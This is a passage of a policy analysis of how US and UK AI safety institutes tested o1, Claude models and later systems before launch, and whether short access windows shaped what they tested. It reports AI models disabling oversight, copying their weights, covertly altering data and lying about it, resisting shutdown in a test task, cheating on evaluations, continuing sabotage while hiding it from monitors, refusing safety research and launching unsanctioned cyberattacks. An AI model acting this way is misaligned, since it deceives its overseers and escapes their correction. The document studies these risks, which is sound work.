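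Whatever the reason, the omission doesn't fit the simplest claim about short windows. The joint test left out the safeguard tests, although they were about misuse and ready to run, and kept the software tasks, which have much less to do with misuse.

### Running everything twice

The early version of o1 handled tools badly. When a model works as an agent, it has to write each request in a form that the testers' software can turn into a command. If a request is malformed, no command runs, and the model can fail a task it could otherwise complete.

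The testers adapted their agents to cope, but some faults remained after the full run. Staff returned to the practice tasks to reduce these faults, then ran the full set again, which they had not needed to do in October. If the automated tests took three working days, repeating them used a fifth of a three-week window, not counting the earlier repairs.

Reasoning models were new, and the existing agents had been built around other models. In October, US AISI and UK AISI had optimised their agents particularly for the two versions of Sonnet. They argued that this made their comparison conservative, since they would be unlikely to miss a dangerous gain in a new model that had a favourable setup. In December, an agent design that suited Sonnet would have made a dangerous gain in o1 easier to miss.

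MLAgentBench needed adjustment even though it was a public benchmark. US AISI doubled the number of attempts but cut the limit on each from ten hours of tool time to two. This lowered the maximum tool time for a complete run of one model from 450 hours to 180. The institute may have wanted to save time, or it may have seen that most October attempts finished well before the old limit.

The reference models' scores changed with the setup. The new Sonnet averaged 57% in October and 49% in December, while its predecessor fell from 46–48% to 30%. The December averages match the mean of the eight tasks in the published results, although the text describes nine. The missing task can't explain the whole difference, because even a perfect score on it would have raised the older Sonnet's average only to 38%. The older Sonnet also fell from 47% to 3% on the task of making a language model produce text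 faster. Even when an established test is ready to run, its old scores may not be a safe baseline, so US AISI had to run the reference models again.

### Results

| Test | o1 | Best reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 45% | 35%, new Sonnet and o1-preview | Pass@10 |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 34.5% | 29.8%, new Sonnet | Pass@1 |
| UK cyber, technical non-expert | 79% | 90%, new Sonnet | Pass@10 |
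| UK cyber, apprentice (13 tasks) | 46% or 36% | 46%, new Sonnet | Pass@10 |
| MLAgentBench | 48% | 49%, new Sonnet and o1-preview | Average of all attempts |
| MLAgentBench | 81% | 78%, o1-preview | Best of ten attempts |
| UK software engineering | 50% | 67%, new Sonnet | Pass@1 |
| UK machine learning | 2% | 2%, new Sonnet | Pass@1 |
| UK general reasoning | 57% | 58%, o1-preview | Pass@1 |

The technical report gives two figures for o1 on apprentice tasks. Its opening summary of the cyber results gives 46%, level with the new Sonnet, but the detailed results and NIST's summary give 36%. The higher figure looks right, because six of 13 tasks is 46% and no whole number of 13 tasks comes to 36%. The lower figure may be a copying error, since o1 also scored 36% on apprentice tasks in vulnerability discovery. This isn't certain, because the report contains at least one other odd figure, a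 60% success rate on three tasks.

o1 did best on Cybench. It solved 18 challenges, including every one that any reference model solved and three that none of the others did. All three were in cryptography. It solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. As in October, no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken human teams longest. o1 did keep solving challenges late in its runs, after the other models had levelled off. The limit of 100 messages had been generous for Sonnet, but it may have cut o1 short.

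In biology, o1 did worse than the human experts on sequences, cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well as they did on tables. The software tools again helped mostly with sequences.

UK AISI's software tasks include a family called Avoid Shutdown, which is closer to a test of loss of control than most published tests. The agent has to set up a program that keeps writing a value to a file after the agent has been shut down, while an adversary may try to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and the new Sonnet in 21%. The task measures capability rather than propensity, and UK AISI classed it as software engineering.

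### The model or the setup?

Oddly, o1 did worse on the easier hacking challenges despite being a newer model with stronger reasoning. This may be due to chance. If the non-expert group still had 29 tasks, as in October, the difference between 79% and 90% is three tasks. On one of those tasks, o1 failed all ten attempts and each version of Sonnet succeeded once in ten, which could easily be luck. UK AISI put most of the differences in its cyber results within the margin of error.

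Chance is a weaker explanation for the software results. In a task family called Bugged Tools, the agent must answer questions correctly even if its tools are faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of about 10,000 attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the new Sonnet. On a task to build a simple web service, the three main reference models succeeded every time. o1 succeeded 80% of the time, though it solved every variant at least once in ten tries. Occasional failures on an easy task look more like unreliable tool use than a lack of programming knowledge.

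o1 did better where reasoning mattered more. It had the highest scores on all three levels of GAIA, the questions for AI assistants, and on finding facts in local copies of websites and papers. Its new successes on Cybench also came in cryptography, where much of the work is mathematical. Together, these results suggest a capable model that often had trouble with the software around it.

It is harder to say how much of that trouble UK AISI could have removed. The institutes adapted their agents to o1, but UK AISI's account of its software agent describes development runs on the new Sonnet and GPT-4o. UK AISI corrected serious errors but didn't otherwise adjust the agent to raise scores. Extra weeks would probably have helped. On Bugged Tools, however, o1 itself may have trusted bad tools too readily, and a better agent would not necessarily have fixed that.

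*o1*, an entry in the model database of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the version released on 17 December a score of 141 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The September release of o1-preview scored 135 and the October Sonnet 133. These scores are evidence against o1 being weak overall, but the listed benchmarks are mostly questions in mathematics, science and reasoning, which reveal little about how well it uses tools.

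### Which o1 did the testers have?

The public argument about versions began with OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published alongside o1. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi complained that o1 often scored below o1-preview on the card's tests, and concluded that much of the testing had used a different model from the one released. He quoted an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who wrote that the company had run its catastrophic risk tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during training. Roon said this checkpoint was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". OpenAI did not substantively answer Zvi's questions before he published.

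Zvi thought the mismatch defeated the purpose of the card, which was to check the model the public would get for dangerous abilities. Roon's defence was that such tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, and that OpenAI had to write these documents quickly because progress was so fast. But a low score from a version that follows instructions badly is poor evidence that a better version is safe.

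The two institutes did not test the released model, though Zvi had also hoped they had. They were much more open about this than OpenAI was. US AISI and UK AISI said they had tested an "early version" and made no claims about other versions. But elsewhere they described the model as a version of o1 released on 5 December, which could easily mislead a reader who missed the disclaimer. It isn't publicly known whether they had the same checkpoint that OpenAI used for its own risk tests. METR also had an earlier checkpoint, and it judged about 70% of the failures it saw to be probably spurious.

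A longer testing window helps less when testers have only an early version of the model, because they still have to guess how the released model differs from it. The simplest remedy is to rerun the tests on the final model, which is much easier when a machine scores them. OpenAI did roughly this for its next reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, the company ran its red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final version, and all its other evaluations on the final one. It judged that the results from the near-final version still held. Even though OpenAI had no access window to negotiate, it left the tests that needed people on the older version.

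### What the testers added

For the December cyber tests, experts from US AISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read transcripts of o1 and the reference models. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench tasks were, and on what each model's strengths and limits might mean for real attacks. Five models made ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, producing 2,000 transcripts, so the reviewers probably read a selection. NIST also credits the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping on biology. Its summary of the October test did not name any outside agency.

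US AISI also converted five groups of biology sequence questions, 200 in all, from multiple choice to free response, because a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating the wrong options. Staff chose these groups because each question had a single clear answer that a program could grade. Most models did worse without the options. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a DNA fragment length of 380 where the key had 379.

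US AISI also added a majority vote, asking o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and taking its most frequent answer. With tools, o1 matched the human experts under this method. Someone in a laboratory could use the same method without knowing which answer is right, so the result is more relevant to biological misuse than a Pass@10 score would be. US AISI cited cost, not time, as its reason for not repeating the vote on the 600 sequence questions, which would have taken 12,000 runs for each model.

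These additions show that the window had room for more than quick automated tests. Expert review is slow, and mandate explains the security agencies' involvement better than a need for speed does. But the additions also suited a short window. Reviewers don't need the model to read transcripts, so they can do it after access has ended. Staff can convert questions in advance and try them on released models. The majority vote only required more runs of a test that US AISI already had.

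The testing of o1 included less of the expert work that requires access to the model. UK AISI did not report repeating the manual coaching it had tried with the new Sonnet. It wrote that the "time constraints and limitations" of the exercise kept it from assessing the upper limit of o1's abilities, and that more time for elicitation and manual probing would have yielded more insight. In one case it relied on earlier testing of o1-preview, which had found that the model could warn users when a hacking technique might trigger security alerts and advise them on how to avoid them. UK AISI judged that o1 could probably do the same, because it had done better than o1-preview on the automated tasks in that area.

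## Would more time have changed what was tested?

We can't observe what institutes would have tested in autumn 2024 with longer windows, so any answer has to come from comparisons. Other organisations tested the same models before the same launches, and UK AISI tested newer models in 2025 and 2026 with a different mix of tests. Neither comparison isolates the effect of time, but together they narrow down what a longer window could have changed.

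### Scheming tests on o1

Apollo Research tested o1 for scheming. In Apollo's scenarios, the model had a goal and then found out that the people it worked for wanted something else. It could fall into line, pursue its own goal openly, or do so in secret. The o1 system card by OpenAI (2024) gives these rates:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, without a strong push toward its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
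| Tried to switch off what looked like oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Tried to copy what looked like its own weights | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Covertly changed data to suit its goal | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

When Apollo questioned o1 about these actions afterwards, it denied them or made up an explanation in 99% of cases.

Apollo thus finished an alignment evaluation before the same launch for which the institutes published results on biology, cyber and software. The length of Apollo's access isn't public, so it may have had more or less time than the institutes. OpenAI states only that outside red teamers had access to successive versions of o1 from October to early December 2024, at most 65 days.

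This rules out the simplest version of the time explanation, that only misuse tests could be ready for a launch. Lack of time could still explain the institutes' choice, though. Apollo specialises in deception and had one suite to run, while the institutes were repairing and rerunning tests on three subjects for a model that handled tools badly. The institutes would have had to drop something or find more people to add a scheming suite.

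Apollo's results also bear on the state of the science, because the tests had clear scores and reference models, which the insider-trading demonstration of 2023 had mostly lacked. Its assessment in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) consisted of 14 tasks on abilities that scheming would require, such as reasoning about oneself and about other people's beliefs. By December, Apollo was measuring scheming itself. A small organisation had therefore taken only a few months to produce something that OpenAI was willing to publish.

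But the rates depended heavily on the instructions. Without the strong push, covert changes to data fell from 19% to 6%, and nobody knew which figure was closer to ordinary use. Apollo thought o1 was too weak as an agent for its scheming to be catastrophic, but said the tests were not designed to assess that risk directly. An official could learn from the card that o1 could scheme, but not much about how serious the risk was.

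One of the 14 tasks Apollo used on GPT-4o came from UK AISI. It was a set of questions about what people in short stories believe, including what one person thinks another believes. An institute that had this test ready could have run it on the upgraded Sonnet or o1 in very little time, so a shortage of days doesn't explain why the published joint results leave it out. The test may no longer have been informative, since GPT-4o already did very well on it but did poorly when it had to apply the same skill as an agent.

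OpenAI's own tests of o1 are another useful comparison, because the company could test the model throughout its development. Under its framework for catastrophic risks, OpenAI rated o1 "medium" on persuasion and weapons, and lower on cyber and autonomy. So a method for testing persuasion existed. The institutes may have lacked the time for such a test, especially if it needed human participants. But OpenAI's written framework also required it to rate persuasion, and neither institute had a similar obligation.

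OpenAI also had a quick test for deception, which used a language model to check about 100,000 of the tested model's responses and the reasoning behind them. The checker flagged 0.17% as deceptive. On a small set of examples with known answers, it had been right 92% of the time. These two numbers together don't give an estimate of how often the model deceives people, because some of the flagged answers were harmless and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many deceptions the checker missed. More running time would not have fixed either problem.

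### METR and the value of extra work

METR tested both models for autonomy. When Anthropic launched the upgraded Sonnet, METR announced that it had already made an independent assessment and would report soon, according to *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its report on Sonnet and o1 to 31 January 2025, 101 days after Sonnet's launch and 57 days after o1's. NIST's reports came out 28 and 13 days after those launches. Neither developer's account includes METR's access time.

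METR's work on o1 is the clearest public example of extra effort changing a result. With METR's basic scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step, o1 did better than Sonnet had with the basic scaffold, and about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR still didn't think this was the limit of what the model could do.

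The extra work changed the score but not what was tested. METR also didn't know which formats OpenAI had trained the model to use when calling tools, and more days might not have solved that problem. A page of documentation from OpenAI might have helped as much as another week of access.

METR also tested models without a launch deadline. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) covers a model with publicly downloadable weights. METR tested a copy hosted by another company, with no arrangement with the developer, DeepSeek. It again used its general autonomy tasks, and ranked DeepSeek-V3 level with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below both o1 and the upgraded Sonnet. METR was still working on the same subject in June 2026. Anthropic reported that METR's testing agreed with its own view that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research and development.

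METR evidently studies autonomy whatever its deadlines, which is unsurprising for an organisation set up to do so. UK AISI has a wider remit, and it covered more subjects when it had no launch to meet. Posts on its website include a large study of how people use chatbots for political information (September 2025), persuasion experiments published in *Science* (December 2025) and work on models that flatter their users (April 2026). The joint tests did not cover these subjects.

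This is good evidence for the time explanation, at least for effects on society, because an institute that wants to run experiments with many people will use models that are already public. It is weaker evidence for subjects that need no participants. UK AISI's quick test for biased career advice was ready by early 2024, but nobody has published a result from it for an unreleased model.

### Alignment tests before launch

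On 26 November 2025, thirteen months after the upgraded Sonnet came out, UK AISI published alignment results that included an unreleased model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. The four models were a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.

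Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the models. The Opus 4.5 preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, though, mostly with research that the models described as inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. The preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. Souly and colleagues warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident nobody would notice, and their tests would probably miss such a model.

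The case study contains signs that access still limited the work. The team chose some scenarios after working with an earlier version of the Opus 4.5 preview, so it could not have prepared those entirely in advance. It had to use the released Opus 4.5 for one comparison because the preview was unavailable. It could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, and more time would not have changed that.

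The second round came five months later, in April 2026, when AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on 297 scenarios and four models, two of them unreleased versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Again, no model spontaneously sabotaged research, and the two unreleased models hardly ever refused to help.

A new test gave less reassuring results. The testers placed each model partway through a task in which earlier steps already showed an attempt at sabotage, and recorded whether it continued. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 never. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning mentioned the sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This matters for monitoring, because a supervisor who read only the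 output would have missed the sabotage in most of those cases. UK AISI didn't know why Mythos Preview differed.

By this second round, the alignment tests were established evaluations. The scenarios already existed, language models did most of the grading while people checked the results, and released models served as the comparison. The same features had made public biology questions and hacking challenges convenient in 2024. Once alignment tests had them too, institutes could run them even in a short window.

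Access doesn't seem to have increased in the meantime. UK AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and no pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports concern about it in Whitehall. These are only two models, and the windows for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview may have been longer. Still, the known cases don't support the idea that longer windows led to the alignment tests.

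Some alignment problems may take longer to find than any launch schedule allows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after a new 24-hour alignment review, when staff were using the model internally under monitoring. Long tasks on a network had been hard to test in a short period. Anthropic had all the access it wanted, so another two weeks for UK AISI might not have revealed the behaviour either.

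The American record is thinner because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Its public work concerns security. In July 2026, it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. They also helped the company Gray Swan create a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Anthropic now uses that benchmark on successive models. Anthropic (2026) reports that an attacker with 15 tries had an 83.2% chance of success against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 7.1% against Haiku 5.5. None of this work evaluates alignment as the British tests do, though CAISI may have run alignment evaluations privately.

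### Questions that came out of the cyber tests

Some of UK AISI's newer alignment work began with odd results in misuse tests. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models were cheating in its evaluations by exploiting the task or the test environment to reach the goal. Every model it had checked for cheating attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their reasoning often didn't mention it. Cheating makes capability scores unreliable, so testers had to study it even if they cared only about hacking.

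UK AISI then disclosed more serious behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation, in which its AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A later post examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a new evaluation of such behaviour in simulation. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

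This test is hard to classify as either misuse or alignment, because it concerns hacking but examines what a model does when no one has told it to attack. The three explanations don't account for it well. The institute most likely created it after something went wrong in its own tests. A longer window in 2024 could not have prompted it, because no model the institutes tested that year was good enough at hacking to cause such an incident. The testers did need time with the models to arrive at this new question, but they spent that time testing many models over two years.

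### Misuse tests that outgrew the quick format

The misuse suite has become much more elaborate. If short windows had pushed the institutes toward quick tests, it should have stayed quick. In October 2024 most of UK AISI's hacking challenges suited a software engineer or an apprentice in security. By April 2026, according to UK AISI, Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of expert-level challenges. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

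The institute therefore needed harder tests. One of its new tests simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview's higher average came mainly from the three attempts that completed every step. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten is also a rough measurement, statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Narrowing that range would take many more long attempts.

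UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* adds that Mythos Preview was not far ahead of its rivals on isolated tasks, and that it struggled with another exercise, which simulates disruption of industrial control systems. A tester using only short challenges would have underestimated the model's advantage in linking many steps together, so the old format was inadequate even for the subject it was designed to test.

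The institute built these simulations between launches. In early 2026 it tried seven models on two of them, then used them on new releases. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one, and Anthropic included UK AISI's cyber simulation results in the Claude Opus 5 system card that July. So a test that is expensive to build can be reused at later launches. These simulations are slow by 2024 standards, but running and scoring them is still automated.

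Running time may become a harder limit. In October 2024, halving the number of messages allowed on Cybench barely changed the upgraded Sonnet's score. UK AISI has since found that recent models need high text limits to show what they can do in cyber tests, and that raising the usual limits changes the results. It has also released a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimates are stable enough, which suggests it is short of computing, time or both.

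Quick tests appeal even to testers who have plenty of time. Anthropic used only automated tests to measure the chemical and biological skills of Haiku 5.5, a small model that it considered well behind the frontier. It skipped the studies with experts and participants that it runs on stronger models. The company set its own schedule and judged that the slower work wasn't worth doing for this model. UK AISI's tiers are based on the same reasoning.

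### Predictions and findings

| Comparison | If short windows decided | If mandate decided | If available science decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other testers, same launches, 2024 | Any subject with a ready-made test | Each tester keeps to its own purpose | No tests of deception, or none that people trust | Apollo tested scheming and METR tested autonomy; Apollo's results said little about the size of the risk |
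| Work without a launch deadline | More subjects | The same subjects | The same subjects in more depth | METR kept to autonomy; UK AISI added persuasion and political information |
| UK AISI's launch tests, 2025–26 | New subjects only if quick to test | New subjects if priorities change | New subjects once usable tests exist | Alignment tests, mostly automated |
| The misuse tests | Stay quick | Go deeper into priority subjects | Get harder as people learn to build them | A 32-step network attack, run by machine |
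| American tests as policy moved toward cyber | No change | Narrow toward cyber | No change | Published work concerns security, but there is little of it |

In this table, the time explanation accounts fairly well for the form of the tests but poorly for their subjects. The new launch tests on alignment and hacking are mostly automated, and the studies that need large numbers of people use released models. But alignment entered the launch tests while access remained short. The science explanation fits that change best, though Apollo's work on o1 counts against it, because a usable test of scheming existed before the institutes had one of their own.

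In late 2024, a testing window two or three times as long would probably have produced better scores and more attacks on the safeguards. It could also have left time for a scheming suite borrowed from Apollo, if the institutes had wanted one. It would not have produced the sabotage tests of 2025. Souly and colleagues ran their scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it worked best, and that model didn't exist in 2024.

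This dependence on newer models is one of several reasons to be careful when comparing tests over time. Better models make better testing tools, but they also make some risks worth testing. Sabotage of safety research matters once companies rely on AI for that research, which they did much less in 2024. The institutes may have left the subject out in 2024 only because it wasn't yet important, and nothing in the later record rules that out.

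The effect of staff numbers is harder to separate from the effect of time. UK AISI had a few dozen technical researchers in 2024, and its posts now come from groups working on red teaming, control, human influence and model transparency, as well as on chemistry, biology and cyber. If an alignment group can work on a model in the same week as a biology group, adding staff has the same effect as adding days. The wider range of subjects in 2025 and 2026 is therefore consistent with the institute having been short of working hours in 2024, even if the testing windows never got longer.

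The mandates changed too, and in different directions. The month after its name change in 2025, UK AISI published an approach covering both misuse and loss of control, while American policy moved toward cyber. UK AISI also used to publish less, so it may have fitted alignment tests into the short pre-launch windows earlier than the public record suggests.

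## What longer access would add, and how testers could get it

With longer access to a model, testers can let it work longer on each task, put more staff hours into improving their software or attacking the model's safeguards, or begin slow work such as laboratory trials. UK AISI has published figures showing large gains from longer runs and extra staff hours, though testers could have achieved some of these gains in a short testing window.

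### What more effort has found

Most tests cap the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model may read and write on each task. *More compute, more capability*, a post UK AISI published in the summer of 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. Extra tokens made no difference on HealthBench, a set of health questions, where every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack.

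The cap also affects estimates of the length of task a model can complete. One common measure is the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models on the institute's hacking tasks, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. These figures come from a fitted curve, so they are less certain than a count of solved tasks, but the fitting probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference.

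None of this measures access time directly. If a model processes 1,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output, a run of 50 million tokens would take about 14 hours. Ten such runs would take the same time in parallel, but nearly six days one after another. Long runs can therefore fit into a short window if the developer allows enough of them at once.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind the post, describes runs with allowances of 5 to 30 million tokens each, ten to a thousand times the usual amount, in which the model could submit up to 999 answers. This setup imitates hacking reasonably well but, like a Pass@10 score, is a poor model of laboratory work.

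A post on metrics by METR (2026) offers a sensible rule for deciding when extra spending is worthwhile. If more spending barely changes the score, testers can report the plain score, but if it changes the score a lot, they need a measure that accounts for the spending. In October 2024 the upgraded Sonnet gained almost nothing on Cybench from a doubled message limit, so the plain score was adequate. Even so, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had spent much less on testing the models than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so the results might understate the models' abilities. They could have corrected some of this with a bigger budget in the same number of days.

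Staff work is harder to shorten. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of concentrated work on the software around one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved software also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the ordinary version needed. The report is unclear about whether staff tuned the software on the same tasks they used to measure the gain. If they did, the true gain is probably smaller. The institute allows at most two weeks for the whole second tier of its testing, so a team with three weeks in total could hardly have done this work during the window. It could have done much of it on an older model, but such improvements don't always carry over to a new one, as the o1 tests showed.

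Safeguards now take longer to break. UK AISI compared two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over 7 hours for the newer one. That is still only a day's work, and the institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. If the next increase were as large, the attack would take about 280 hours, or seven weeks for one person working full time. This is only a supposition, because two systems are too few to establish a trend and some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks. UK AISI has also developed an automated way to find attacks on the best-defended systems, which may save experts some time.

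All of these gains came in subjects that the institutes had already chosen to test. They are good evidence that hurried testers underestimate a model, but they don't show whether testers with more time would test other subjects.

### The follow-up to the Sonnet test

US AISI and UK AISI planned to get more testing time after launch, writing in the Sonnet report that they would carry out "further, more extensive post-deployment evaluations" under their agreements with the companies. UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, contains no such follow-up. The closest equivalent in the joint reports is the o1 test six weeks later, when the institutes reran Sonnet as a reference model.

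They may have done more in private, or nobody may have seen much point in it, because newer models soon replaced the Sonnet and each launch brought its own deadline. The institute's later studies of released models, such as those on persuasion and political information, covered several models at once and were as much about people as about the models.

Testing after release removes the launch deadline, but testers still need special access from the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that the commercial version of a model has guardrails, which can hide what the model is able to do, and usage limits, which can prevent outsiders from running enough tests for a reliable result. The public would also already have the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

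### What short tests can support

The best argument for short, established tests is that testers can repeat them. UK AISI's report draws on work with more than 30 systems over two years. The best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On 11 tasks related to self-replication, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. These tasks are simplified, and the institute does not claim that a model that passes them could copy itself across the real internet. But repeated tests show governments that success rates are rising, which a thorough study of a single model could not have done, and this gives them time to prepare slower and more realistic tests.

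In its 2024 account of its methods, UK AISI also argued that independent results let outsiders check companies' claims and give companies a reason to improve. This works even if the test is shallow, provided it tests what the company made a claim about.

UK AISI's own findings on tokens weaken the argument for keeping scores comparable. With a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could manage was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of them. Comparable scores can therefore understate how fast models are improving. UK AISI now tests at several budgets, which preserves the old comparison and adds the higher figure but requires more computing.

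Pass rates also don't show how a model got its result. UK AISI staff make this point in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, and add that pass rates are the main figures the institute reports from its pre-launch tests. Two models can solve the same share of tasks even if one is more likely to do damage along the way or misreport its progress. Testers can find this out by reading the transcripts, which takes staff time but no extra access to the model.

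The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks the problem goes beyond short testing windows. In 2024, after speaking to dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society, it concluded that model tests are not enough to show that AI products are safe for the people who use them. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests that make it look good. Small changes to a product can undo its safety features, so a result for one version may mean little for the next. Safety also depends on where and how people use a product, which tests of the underlying model don't cover.

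Longer access would help with the problem of versions if testers got the final model in time to repeat their tests. UK AISI already had a partial answer to contaminated tests because it keeps many of its questions private. However long they had with the model, testers could address the objection about context only by studying products in use, such as a hospital's or a bank's.

Many evaluators also told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current practice suits companies better than the public or regulators. The institute wrote that large developers have commercial reasons to test performance and the harms that would embarrass them. If so, commercial interest also influences what developers test, and giving outsiders more days would not remove that influence.

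Defenders and critics of the tests agree more than they seem to. US AISI and UK AISI warned readers of the Sonnet report not to take the results as an indication that the model was safe or fit for release. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, agreed that current methods can give useful insights but warned policymakers against relying on them alone. The two sides disagree mainly about what should accompany the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted laws that would let the British institute and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block a release. It estimated that an effective safety regulator would cost more than £100 million a year.

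### Five ways to get more time

Without such laws, outside testers depend on arrangements that developers enter voluntarily. These vary considerably in what they offer, and only the European Union's specifies a number of days.

| Arrangement | What testers get | Minimum period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing during training | Early versions of the model | None stated | The released model may behave differently |
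| Continuing work between launches | Contact with the developer, sometimes its internal systems | None stated | No guarantee of access to the next model |
| EU Code of Practice | Access, information, time and computing for outside evaluators | 20 business days, given as an example | The developer chooses the evaluator, and there are exemptions |
| Embedded evaluators | Offices, equipment and internal tools | None reported | Few staff, and terms that each company sets |
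| White House accord | A pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | None reported | Voluntary |

By October 2024, UK AISI had suggested testing a model when it passes the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release, and again when the developer adds features or outsiders find better ways of using the model. An early version would be most useful for fixing problems with the testers' software. Testers could connect their software to it, find and fix the faults weeks before launch, and then run the full tests on the final version. With o1, the institutes had to fix their software and run the tests on the same early version.

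UK AISI already often works with companies between launches. Its posts mention voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security in September 2025, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards. In July 2026 the institute described attacking the monitors that companies use internally to watch their models, which required more than access to the models themselves. The American memoranda of 2024 also promised access both before and after release. However, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without showing it to UK AISI first, so a good ongoing relationship doesn't guarantee access before the next launch.

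**The EU Code of Practice** is the most specific of the five. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information, computing and time. The English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives at least 20 business days as a suitable length for most kinds of risk and test. Charnock and colleagues call this a requirement, but the Code introduces it with "for example", so a developer could argue for less. They note that external evaluators for Claude Sonnet 4 had one week.

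UK AISI estimates that its first two tiers of testing together take 10 to 20 business days, so the Code's 20 business days would be just enough for both, but not for full expert red teaming or a laboratory trial. But that period also has to cover designing and adapting the tests, so a team that arrives with finished tests has more time to run them.

The Code also lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The joint tests of 2024 did not evaluate manipulation and touched on loss of control only through their software and hacking tasks. If outside testing in Europe turns out to be broader than the joint tests, it will be difficult to tell whether the extra days or the longer list of risks was responsible.

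A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones after an early search, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To claim the second exemption, the developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks. Quick tests would then determine which models get slower ones, much as they do in UK AISI's tiers, and a misleadingly low score could likewise let a model skip the slower tests. A government institute could qualify as an outside evaluator under the Code, but no developer has to choose one.

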